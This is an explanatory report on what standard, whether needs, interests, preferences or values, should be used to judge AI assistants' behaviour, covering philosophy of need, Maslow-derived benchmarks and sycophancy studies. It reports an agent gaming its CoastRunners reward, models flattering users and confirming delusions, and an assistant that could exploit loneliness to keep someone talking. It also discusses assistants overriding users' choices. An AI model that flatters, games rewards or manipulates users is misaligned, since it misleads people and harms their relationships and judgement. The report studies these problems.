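# Specifying human needs and interests as the standard for evaluating AI behaviour

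## What needs, interests, preferences and values are

Developers and outside researchers evaluate AI assistants such as ChatGPT by scoring their behaviour in test conversations. Arithmetic answers can be checked against an answer key, but there is no key for whether an assistant's behaviour was good for the person using it. To judge that, the scorer has to start from a stated account of what is good for people, called the reference standard. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed many such standards, and they disagree even about whether a standard should describe what people ask for, what they prefer, what they need, what is in their interest, or what they believe to be right.

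A student asks an assistant at nine in the evening for a 1,500-word essay on the causes of the First World War, due the next morning. She would rather have a finished essay than an hour's help with her own draft. She has slept badly for three nights and can barely follow a paragraph. She hopes to become a lawyer, and lawyers spend much of their time building arguments in writing. She also thinks that handing in someone else's work is cheating. An assistant that followed her request or her preference would write the essay. If it went by her need for rest, it would suggest that she ask her tutor for an extension and go to bed. To serve her interest in a legal career, it would work through the argument with her. If it respected her values, it would not write anything she means to hand in as her own.

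In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values. From here on, a preference means a person's ranking of options. Observers infer it from her choices or ask her, and the two methods can give different results. For example, the student who takes the ready-made essay tonight might well have said in September that she would rather write her own.

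A value is a belief, held by a person or a group, about what is worth pursuing or how one ought to act. People can knowingly act against their values, so the student's choice tonight doesn't show that she no longer considers it cheating. Gabriel describes values as facts about what is good or bad, but notes that philosophers dispute whether such facts exist. He adds that in practice developers can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about them.

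### Needs

Most claims about need have the form "A needs X in order to Y", where A is whoever has the need, X is the thing needed, and Y is the end that X serves. For example, the student needs a laptop in order to type and a thousand more words in order to reach the word limit. *Winter is coming*, a 2023 study of how laypeople think about needs, uses the same form and allows A to be a household or a company and X to be a personal relationship.

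The schema invites an objection that Brian Barry made in 1965, and that Brock and Miller describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. If everything needed is needed for some end Y, then all the moral weight belongs to Y. For example, an arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but nobody has a reason to give him one. Barry granted that everybody knows the end in some core cases, such as health, but held that even then the need derives from the end, and that the only interesting questions are about ends.

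David Wiggins replied that "need" has a second, stronger sense, in which the purpose is part of the meaning. In this sense, "A needs X" means that A must have X to avoid harm. We can sensibly ask what Mary needs a hat for, because the answer (to avoid sunburn) is informative, but it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs its nappy changed for. Wiggins also graded needs by how grave the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, whether the need is entrenched, meaning that it can't be modified, and whether something else could substitute for what is needed. He thought that the needs that count morally are those where the harm is bad, the need is entrenched and substitutes are scarce.

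Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "need" has two senses. He compares "needs" with "must". "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" both describe what some standard requires, and only the standard differs. Fletcher finds it plausible that the standard in the water case is the avoidance of harm. He uses this to argue against philosophers who treat need as a basic moral idea that nothing else can explain, since harm would explain it. An evaluator can probably leave that dispute open, because someone has to specify the standard whoever is right. The rest of this report does so by defining a need as something whose absence seriously harms a person, whether or not she wants it.

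It is hard to say exactly what "absence harms" means. On Wiggins's account, roughly, I need X if I have X in every realistically conceivable future in which I come to no harm. *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) describes someone who wakes up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. She needs warm clothes and a campfire, and she would certainly accept a dune buggy. But she survives in some futures with the clothes and in others with the fire, so on Wiggins's account she needs none of these in particular, only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". The account also implies that I need to skip tomorrow's painful but worthwhile dental appointment, because there is a time tomorrow when I will be unharmed only if I skip it. And it has trouble with seat belts and vaccines, which people need even though many would be unharmed without them.

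Colton's remedy is to compare how a person's life would go with X and without it. The person needs X if their life would go worse without it, in a particular way tied to a threshold below which life is not going satisfactorily. A second version covers risks by using expected rather than actual quality of life. Colton thinks the ordinary notion of need sets the threshold at a life that is going well, which is more than a minimally decent one, but the analysis lets others set it elsewhere. The comparison suits the student's case better than Wiggins's test does. An extension, a plan for a shorter draft or a friend's notes might each get her through, so no single reply is indispensable to her, but she may still need any one of them.

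Harry Frankfurt made the distinction between needing and wanting explicit in 1984 by sorting needs according to the desires behind them. Someone may need a thing only to satisfy a desire he could drop, as a collector needs one more stamp. An addict needs the drug because of a desire he can't get rid of. A sick person needs medicine whatever he desires. Frankfurt held that denying people what they need harms them only in the last two cases, and that only those needs have the moral force people usually hear in the word. A rough test is whether the harm would remain if the desire were gone. For example, three bad nights will still affect a student who has no wish to sleep.

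Sceptics answer that the line between needs and wants moves. Refrigerators, central heating and the Internet all began as things people merely wanted, so perhaps a need is just a desire that society has come to expect everyone to be able to satisfy. David Miller's account of need contains a reply. He counts it as harm when someone can't live a minimally decent life in her own society. Such a life requires literacy in a technologically advanced society, but not everywhere. On this view, the requirements of a decent life have changed, and merely wanting something still doesn't create a need. This seems right about literacy and Internet access, though it makes needs depend a good deal on local norms of decency, which an evaluator then has to find out.

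The difference between dispositional and occurrent needs is easy to miss when scoring conversations. Philosophers say everyone has a dispositional need for sleep, because human beings require it. Only someone who has gone without sleep has an occurrent need for it, which gives other people a reason to do something now. An assistant that sends every student to bed at nine is treating a dispositional need as an occurrent one.

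### Interests

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg defines having an interest in something as having a stake in it, meaning that a person stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. In everyday speech, by contrast, an interest is often just something a person finds interesting. The image of a stake comes from betting. Feinberg concedes in a footnote that the definition is strictly speaking circular, because one has to know what counts as gaining or losing, but he keeps it because it brings out the link between interests and risk.

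He divides interests into two kinds. Welfare interests are interests in what a person needs to pursue any other aim, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are her long-range aims, such as producing a book, raising a family or advancing a cause. Health is in her interest even if she doesn't care about it, but producing the book is in her interest because she wants to do it, and would no longer be if she stopped wanting to.

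Yet a want, even a strong one, is not enough to create an interest. A football fan who has no money on the match may badly want his team to win, but in Feinberg's view he has no stake in the result, even though he will be disappointed if they lose. A passing wish to go to the cinema doesn't create a stake either. The want has to be stable and fairly deep-rooted, and the person must be able to reasonably hope for its fulfilment and influence it by her own efforts. By that measure, the student's legal career is an interest, while her wish to be done with the essay tonight is only a momentary desire.

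Interests therefore include more than needs. An interest is whatever makes a person's life go better, and needs are the most urgent interests. Becoming a lawyer is an interest of the student's but not a need, because she could live decently without it. Not all interests are selfish. Feinberg argues that a loving parent has a stake of her own in her child's well-being, so anyone who injures the child also harms the parent.

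The hard case is whether it is in the student's interest to become more honest or more diligent if she has no wish to. Some philosophers say that it is, because becoming a better person is part of one's good whatever one wants. Feinberg disagrees. He imagines someone cold-hearted, greedy and content, and says that this person is both evil and well off. He thinks a bad character harms its owner only if she has a stake in being good or if it gets in the way of her other aims. Evaluators on both sides would credit the assistant for helping the student learn to argue, since she wants to practise law. If she had no such plans, they could disagree, because only the evaluator who followed Feinberg would need to find some other aim of hers that the skill served.

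### Three families of theories of well-being

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Theories of well-being are attempts to explain what it consists of, and philosophers usually sort them into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. For the student, the relief of having an essay counts in favour and a morning of dread counts against. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, for life, while you float in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they care about actually doing things and having real friends as well as how their lives feel. A hedonist can answer that people are merely squeamish about the tank. But an assistant that kept its users happy all day with false praise would do well on a purely hedonist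 standard, and few evaluators would accept that result.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The theory's main appeal is that it lets her determine what is good for her. But people also want things that harm them or seem worthless. Gabriel gives the example of someone who devotes his energy to counting the blades of grass in a field, at the cost of his health and relationships. People who have had little may also come to want little (an adaptive preference), so that satisfying their desires leaves them badly off. A common response is to count only the desires a person would have if she were informed and reasoned well. Gabriel, following Hume, doubts that this is enough, since someone who is fully informed and reasons well could still have any aim, including self-harm.

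Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Gabriel's examples include health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he thinks that disagreement about the core of such a list is fairly narrow. Critics usually object that somebody has to write the list, and that it is odd to call something good for a person who is indifferent to it. Giving the people concerned a say in drawing up the list partly answers these objections, but it doesn't help a person who disagrees with the result. Standards based on needs are closest to this family of theories. Hedonists and desire theorists can also use a list, as a record of what tends to make people happy or of what nearly everyone wants.

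### The parts of an AI evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that different teams can run different systems on it and compare the results. For the essay case, it might hold two hundred opening messages from students under pressure. But an opening message contains little information about the student, and real students are slow and expensive to recruit, so testers often use a simulated user, which is a language model (the kind of program that underlies the assistants) instructed to play the person. Testers might tell it to play a student who is exhausted, wants to be a lawyer and disapproves of cheating, and to mention these things only if the assistant asks.

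Testers then score the conversation using a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points attached. Its smallest unit is a metric, one observable behaviour with a rule for deciding whether a conversation shows it, such as whether the assistant asks what the student has written so far before it produces any of the essay. People can apply a rubric by hand, but for thousands of conversations testers commonly use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores each transcript against the criteria. The judge's only evidence about the student is the transcript, so its score can't account for how the student fared the next morning.

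These evaluation methods work equally well with a bad standard. A transcript in which the assistant writes the essay at once gets full marks if the judge's rubric rewards doing as the user asked, but fails if the rubric rewards finding out what the student needs.

So a reference standard needs at least a list of goods, such as rest, skill and control over one's own decisions, and a way to tell when a behaviour helps or harms one of them. Colton's comparison is a reasonable start, but the evaluator still has to choose what to compare against. The student's evening with this reply might be better than an evening with no assistant but worse than one with a more careful assistant.

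The standard also needs a rule for when the goods on its list conflict. James Griffin's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that needs should not always outrank wants. A group of scholars must choose between exercise equipment, which would meet a need for health, and an extension to their library, which they only want but value more. It would be strange to insist on the equipment. A workable rule would have to consider how much is at stake, and Wiggins's questions about gravity, urgency and substitutes are one way to do that. If the student rejects the suggestion to go to bed because she wants to stay up and finish, her decision should probably stand, since one more short night is a modest harm that a free weekend would largely repair. If she mentioned that she hadn't slept for four days and was starting to see things, her decision probably shouldn't settle the matter.

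## Choosing between what people prefer and what is good for them

An evaluator could avoid theories of well-being by asking users which of two replies they preferred and giving that one the higher score. Developers have long trained assistants in much this way. They ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant until the preference model rates its replies highly. Anyone who proposes needs or interests as the standard has to show what this simpler method gets wrong and answer the charge that it is arrogant to tell adults what is good for them.

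### Gabriel's route through the six targets

Gabriel arrives at interests by finding fault with four other targets, starting with instructions. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Researchers met the same problem when they trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent scored highly while going round in circles and never finished the race. An agent that followed people's intentions would avoid such mistakes because it would understand what they meant. But people can form intentions out of ignorance or malice, and a fast system will face situations its owner never formed any intention about.

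Revealed preferences are available even when nobody gives an instruction, but any stretch of behaviour fits many different goals. The student might ask for an essay because she wants a good mark, or only because she wants to stop worrying. Behaviour also reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel adds three moral problems. People prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or a habit of heavily discounting the future. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to what they think they can get.

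Informed preferences are what a person would want if she knew everything relevant, so they aren't distorted by ignorance. But nobody can observe them, so the developer has to use some theory to correct her actual preferences. A fully informed person might also still want to harm herself. Some philosophers answer that a truly rational person would choose only worthwhile ends. They disagree about which ends those are, and Gabriel prefers a target that people dispute less.

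He thinks interests are such a target. An assistant that served its user's underlying interests would not help her harm herself, and one that served the interests of a whole group would be less likely to harm any of its members. He also favours interests because he sees fairly narrow disagreement about the core of well-being, and because researchers can gather evidence about what people believe makes their lives go well and what actually does. But he asserts that the disagreement is narrow more than he demonstrates it. Two people who both list health and autonomy can still disagree about whether the student should stay up.

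He also finds three gaps in using interests as the standard. It doesn't settle trade-offs between people. Stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal, and a society may not scapegoat an innocent person even if that would prevent violence. The standard also doesn't settle whose interests count, such as whether those of animals or people not yet born do. And it leaves out goods that may matter apart from anyone's interests, such as the natural environment. The first gap can appear even in a conversation with one user. The ready-made essay might help the student get into law school at the expense of classmates who wrote their own, and an evaluator who scored only her interests would miss that.

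For these reasons Gabriel settles on values as the target, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Moral principles can combine the other targets, for instance by letting a person direct the system within limits that protect everyone's interests. Someone has to choose the principles, and Gabriel argues for seeking a fair way to choose them instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. He still uses interests as a rough boundary, since he holds that AI should not act in ways that damage them.

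### The case against preferences as the foundation

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, attack what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four theses:

1. People act, approximately, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
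3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Researchers who infer preferences from choices often use a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it. β measures how reliably she picks the best option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing what she values most. The researcher infers U from the observed choices.

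The formula treats mistakes as random noise, but people make systematic ones. For example, the way a choice is framed affects what they pick, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. If exhaustion pushes the student towards the ready-made essay every time, the formula will assign her a strong preference for ready-made essays. More data can't fully solve the problem, because behaviour alone can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that she is trying to get what she wants least.

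The other theses also have problems. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent, but not to be worth having. It also assumes that she can rank any two outcomes, but some choices are hard because the options don't seem comparable. Preferences change too, so a system that aims to satisfy the student's preferences needs a way to choose between the ones she had in September and the ones she has tonight. If the system has to combine many people's preferences, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under certain conditions, it must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. One condition is that each person's preferences fit a utility function. And if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, averaging their ratings will hide the harm to those who do.

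Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think preference data works for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also point out that the raters who help train assistants usually answer questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions, rather than saying what they would want as users. So developers who think they are measuring preferences have often already adopted the standard stated in the question. For general assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making that standard explicit and fitting it to the assistant's role.

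Preferentism seems to be common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The exact figures deserve some caution because the sample probably leans towards preference methods. It consists of papers that cited four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Pairs of annotators also disagreed about whether a paper defined values in about a quarter of cases.

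### Adaptive preferences, urgency and needs

Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes on adaptive preferences, observed that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up in better circumstances. For example, a man who has lived alone for years might tell an assistant that he doesn't want company, only a chat with it every evening. An assistant that chats with him does well by the standard of his preferences, but it serves him badly if he has merely stopped hoping for friends.

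Telling him more may not help, since he may already know about the choir down the road. His hopes have changed. But some people like solitude, and they might type exactly the same words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in what people want. If an assistant suspects that a preference is adaptive, it probably has good reason to ask a question or mention the choir, but not to overrule him.

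T. M. Scanlon raised a different problem in his 1975 article *Preference and Urgency*, one that arises even when preferences are informed and freely formed. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man's claim on other people's help with the monument is weaker than his claim on their help in getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from them. Scanlon concluded that the urgency of a claim depends on a standard that people with different tastes can share, rather than on the strength of the person's preference.

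Scanlon's argument concerns what other people owe the man, so it doesn't justify stopping him from building. It also matters less when helping takes little effort, because an assistant can usually advise on both masonry and diet. It matters more when an evaluator has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. If users care intensely about an assistant's jokes and rarely think about whether it notices signs of a medical emergency, weights based on their preferences would give more points to the jokes.

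*Needs and artificial intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022) calls for "needs-aware" AI. It defines a need as something necessary to the well-being or functioning of a person, an organisation or a society, as distinct from a want or craving. It also separates needs from satisfiers, the particular things or activities that meet them. For example, a person may need better nutrition and get it from carrots or cauliflower. An assistant that treats carrots as the need would have no alternative to offer someone who can't get them.

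One article argues that developers often face a conflict between the good of society and commercial pressure, and that measurable needs would help them balance the two. But it doesn't list those needs or provide a way to measure them, and it acknowledges that scholars have no shared definition of need. Much of the article raises questions for others to answer, such as how to represent needs in a form that a system can use and how to tell whether the system has satisfied them.

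### What happens when users get what they like

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much, suggests that the replies people like best are often not the ones that do them the most good, so these objections matter in practice.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models available in 2025 on questions about personal conduct. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

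The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done. On a seven-point scale, participants who got approving replies rated themselves 1.0 to 2.1 points more in the right and 0.5 to 1.3 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were smallest in the live chat. Neither telling participants that a human had written the reply nor making its tone warmer changed either effect significantly.

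Yet people liked the approving replies more. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated these replies 9% higher in quality, both in the live chat and in the first of the imagined conflicts. They trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

In the live experiment, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the approving chatbot was being compared with a harsh critic. Participants might have rated a tactful adviser who raised the other person's point of view higher than either. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. It is clearer who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but there the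 participants had nothing at stake. All three experiments measured people's intentions shortly after the exchange, so the effect on their actual relationships remains unknown.

A defender of informed preferences could reply that the participants didn't know they were being flattered. The preprint partly supports this, since people called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. But users who do notice flattery are divided. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9% of the discussions analysed contained serious concerns, such as ChatGPT validating harmful thoughts. Some users lost motivation when they realised its praise for their work had been empty. Others welcomed the validation and used ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy.

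In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for each. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

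Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for the other two was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

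In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who had acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so an evaluator who waited for users to complain would miss some of the worst cases.

The ratings and the regrets come from different sets of conversations, so the study can't show that the same people first approved and then regretted. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may partly reflect a robust desire to defer. Their standard consists of accurate beliefs and the user's own values, with no list of needs. The findings are good evidence that immediate approval is an unreliable guide, but someone could accept them and still reject needs as the replacement. Some trials of chatbot use have followed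 people's well-being over time, but neither team did.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Its critics hold that an adult is entitled to run her own life, even badly, so long as she doesn't harm others. She knows more about her history and what she can bear than an assistant can learn from a few paragraphs. The people who write the list of needs used to train the assistant have never met her, and she can't vote them out. Their interference also reaches far more people than a meddling friend's, because the developer applies the list to every user, and ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million a week by the time Sharma and colleagues wrote. The idea of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options, makes this worse because it allows the evaluator to treat any disagreement as a symptom of that adjustment.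 And even if overriding a user's choice leaves her better off, it takes away a decision that was hers to make.

Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry. They think people have to discover their own values, and that an AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its judgements for theirs, even when the aim is to help.

One reply is that autonomy is itself a good on most lists, including Gabriel's, so an assistant that lectures the student or secretly steers her would score lower under a needs-based standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that helps a person make an informed choice and remains agnostic about which option is best, rather than trying to optimise her life. A critic can object that this makes autonomy one item among several, so that enough health or security could outweigh it, even though the choice is supposed to be hers. The reply works only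 if the standard gives autonomy great weight and says when, if ever, something else may override it.

Another reply is to use needs only as a floor. The assistant would follow the user's wishes unless doing so threatened her with serious harm, much as Gabriel treats interests as a boundary. The student could then stay up and finish, but an assistant could still act differently once she had started hallucinating. This reduces the cases in which anyone has to overrule her, though someone still has to set the floor. It also makes the standard less informative, because a flattering reply about a quarrel rarely puts anyone below the floor.

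Users can also consent in advance to having a request refused. In September the student could tell the assistant never to write her essays for her, even if she begs. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to defer to an authority, and see more danger when they do so without informed consent or safeguards. Consent answers the objection well until the user withdraws it. If the student asks for the essay tonight anyway, the assistant has to decide which of her two instructions has more authority, and it can't decide that from her preferences alone. A reasonable policy might be to remind her of what she said in September and then let her choose.

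Anthropic and OpenAI both look for a middle position between what users prefer and what is good for them in the documents that set out how their assistants should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and warns against both flattery and moralising. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI also rejects sycophancy, and asks the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests, as shown by things like her long-term goals, and then to respect her decision.

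The main difference is that OpenAI ties the user's good closely to goals the user has or would recognise, while Anthropic also gives well-being a separate weight. For the student who wants to be a lawyer, both approaches would probably lead an assistant to mention what she would lose by not writing the essay herself. They could lead to different responses to the man who says he wants no company, because his evenings with the assistant don't conflict with any goal he has stated.

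## Maslow's hierarchy and the lists descended from it

Anyone who uses needs as the standard has to say which needs count. The American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed the best-known list in 1943. Researchers who test AI models have used his list and later ones by the psychologists Clayton Alderfer and Steven Reiss.

### What Maslow claimed

Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, describes at least five sets of basic needs:

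- physiological needs, such as food, water and sleep
- safety, including stability and a predictable world
- love, meaning affection and a place in a group
- esteem, which covers both self-respect and the respect of others
- self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming

Maslow orders the needs by prepotency, which means that a person who lacks two will want the more basic one more. A dangerously hungry man forgets about poetry and cars, and thinks he would be perfectly happy if he were sure of food for the rest of his life. Once he eats regularly, hunger no longer dominates his behaviour and he starts to want safety, then love, and so on up the list.

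Maslow says the hierarchy describes what people want, which they don't always act on. Needs also emerge gradually, so several can be partly satisfied at once. Using figures he calls arbitrary, he suggests that the average citizen might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualization. He also allows for exceptions, such as people who create art while their other needs go unmet and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. Another is someone who has been unemployed for years and may be content for life with enough to eat, which is an early description of an adaptive preference.

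The qualifications make the theory more believable but harder to test. For example, some people seem to put esteem before love, which looks like a counterexample. Maslow replies that they usually seek esteem because they think it will get them loved.

Textbooks usually draw the hierarchy as a pyramid. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, searched Maslow's publications and archives and found no pyramid. The earliest triangle they found is in a 1957 management book by Keith Davis, who drew it as a flight of steps rising to a peak. They blame the management theorist Douglas McGregor for the popular idea that one need must be fully met before the next appears, which Maslow called a false impression. They also credit McGregor with the idea that a satisfied need no longer motivates anyone, but Maslow says this himself in the 1943 paper.

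A more basic problem for an evaluator is that the hierarchy ranks wants. Maslow lists the relation between needs and what is "good" for a person among the problems he hasn't dealt with, but elsewhere in the paper he compares a lack of love to a lack of vitamins and says that anyone thwarted in a basic need may fairly be called sick. That is close to the idea of a need as something whose absence causes serious harm. But a person can be harmed by the lack of something he doesn't want at the time, as isolation might harm a man who is too hungry to want company. A reference standard depends on the claim about harm, which the order of prepotency doesn't establish.

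### Alderfer's three groups and Reiss's sixteen desires

In 1969 Alderfer reduced Maslow's list to three groups: existence (physical needs and safety), relatedness (relationships with other people) and growth (developing and using one's abilities). He also dropped the strict order. On his account, people can want all three at once, and someone who is frustrated in meeting one kind of need may turn to a more basic one. For example, an employee who gets on with nobody at work may start pressing for higher pay.

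Reiss instead divided motivation more finely, into sixteen basic desires: physical exercise, eating, order, saving, tranquillity, romance, family, acceptance, social contact, independence, vengeance, honour, power, status, curiosity and idealism. He was mainly interested in how strongly different people feel each one. Few people are seriously harmed by going without revenge or status, so his list is one of common motives, only some of which correspond to needs.

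### Whether the order matters

Maslow drew mostly on clinical experience and presented his theory as a framework for future research. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research that followed and found little evidence for his ranking, or for any definite hierarchy. Most studies failed to support the theory, whether they tracked people over time or compared them at a single moment, and the few favourable results came from studies with poor measures or badly chosen comparison groups. Much of this research concerned people at work, few of whom were going hungry, so it probably tested the top of the hierarchy better than the bottom. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede later objected that the order reflects American values.

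Louis Tay and Ed Diener's 2011 paper *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* used a much broader sample of 60,865 people in 123 countries, whom the Gallup World Poll surveyed between 2005 and 2010. According to the University of Illinois, the questions covered money, food, shelter, safety, social support, feeling respected, directing one's own life and having a sense of mastery. Tay and Diener compared the answers with how people rated their lives overall and how often they had good and bad feelings.

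People whose needs were met reported higher well-being in every region of the world. Meeting basic needs such as food and shelter had the strongest link to how people rated their lives, while social support and respect had the strongest link to positive feelings. The link between any one need and well-being was largely the same whether or not the person's other needs were met. For instance, among people who were short of food, those who were respected still tended to feel better.

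Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", with the important exception that people can report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs are "not completely fulfilled". This contradicts the pyramid more than Maslow himself, who thought most people were partly satisfied at every level. Strictly speaking, Tay and Diener didn't test his central claim, which was about which need a deprived person would want most to satisfy. They measured which met needs were associated with a better life, and a hungry person could want food above all else and still be better off for having friends.

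Tay and Diener's question is more useful to an evaluator. Suppose a man who is sleeping in his car in winter asks an assistant to help him write a birthday poem for his daughter. A judge who applied the hierarchy strictly would mark the assistant down for helping with the poem before addressing his housing. The survey does not support that rule. The assistant could still reasonably mention a shelter because sleeping in a car in winter is dangerous, but it would not have to do so before helping with the poem.

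The survey also gives the list some support, though less than Diener's verdict implies. The same people reported both whether their needs were met and their well-being, and cheerful people may be more likely to say that others respect them. Tay and Diener could only examine the needs the poll asked about, so their results can't show that the list is complete or that it sorts needs into the right categories.

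### Tests of whether models recognise motives

AI researchers have put these lists to two different uses. Some test whether a model can work out why a person did something. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 scenarios built from invented characters, Amazon reviews and blog posts. They cover Maslow's five levels, with Reiss's desires as subdivisions. Each scenario has three multiple-choice questions. In one, the model is given the person's behaviour and must choose the motive. In another, it is given the motive and must choose the behaviour, and in the hardest it must choose both. Language models drafted the questions and the researchers corrected them by hand. Five people then answered each question, and at least three of them agreed on 98% of the questions.

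Yong and colleagues tested 29 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o did best with 81%. Asking a model to reason step by step usually lowered its score. They suggest that a model reasoning this way looks for the most logical motive, while people choose the one that best fits the situation.

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses picture stories in which later events can change the most likely explanation for a character's behaviour. In one, a woman reaches for her phone at a formal dinner. She seems to want information, a cognitive need in the expanded, eight-level version of Maslow's hierarchy that the test uses. Then the screen shows a family photograph, and the better answer becomes love and belonging. The test has 1,000 stories and 4,023 behaviours. Each behaviour has four questions, two based on the expanded hierarchy and two on Reiss's desires. For each list,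 one question uses the standard labels and the other offers motives described in terms of the story. More than one answer can be right.

An answer counted as an exact match only if it included every correct option and no others. On the four kinds of question, the best of eight models gave exact matches between 31% and 53% of the time, compared with 61% to 79% for people. No model answered every question about a story correctly in more than 0.8% of stories. Models did fairly well on motives visible in a single scene, such as eating, and badly on independence and status. Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash wrongly added motives nearly three times as often as they missed them. An assistant that did the same might infer that users are lonely just because they ask questions late at night.

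The human figures come from only three computer science graduate students, and three others decided the correct answers. Debbie and the other characters are fictional, so nobody could check the answers with them, and a high score means that a model's interpretations resemble those of a few annotators. Chung and colleagues also used Grok and Gemini models to help build the test, which they acknowledge may have affected the results.

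Neither test measures what a model does after it recognises a need. Recognising a need is probably necessary for serving it reliably, but salespeople and fraudsters are also good at recognising needs. An assistant that recognises a man's loneliness could encourage him to join a choir. It could also use his loneliness to keep him talking every evening, more effectively than an assistant that hadn't noticed it.

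### A test of which needs models put first

The other use is to find out how a model ranks people's needs when it can't meet them all. *PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) borrows the setting of the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration inspector in a fictional dictatorship. Each applicant has incomplete documents and a short story about a need from one of Alderfer's three groups. One is fleeing a drought, another hopes to find the mentor who raised him, and a third has an invitation to present software at a technology summit. As the inspector, the model may approve, deny or arrest the applicant. Its instructions allow it to make "a very limited number" of exceptions on moral grounds but warn of severe consequences if anyone finds out.

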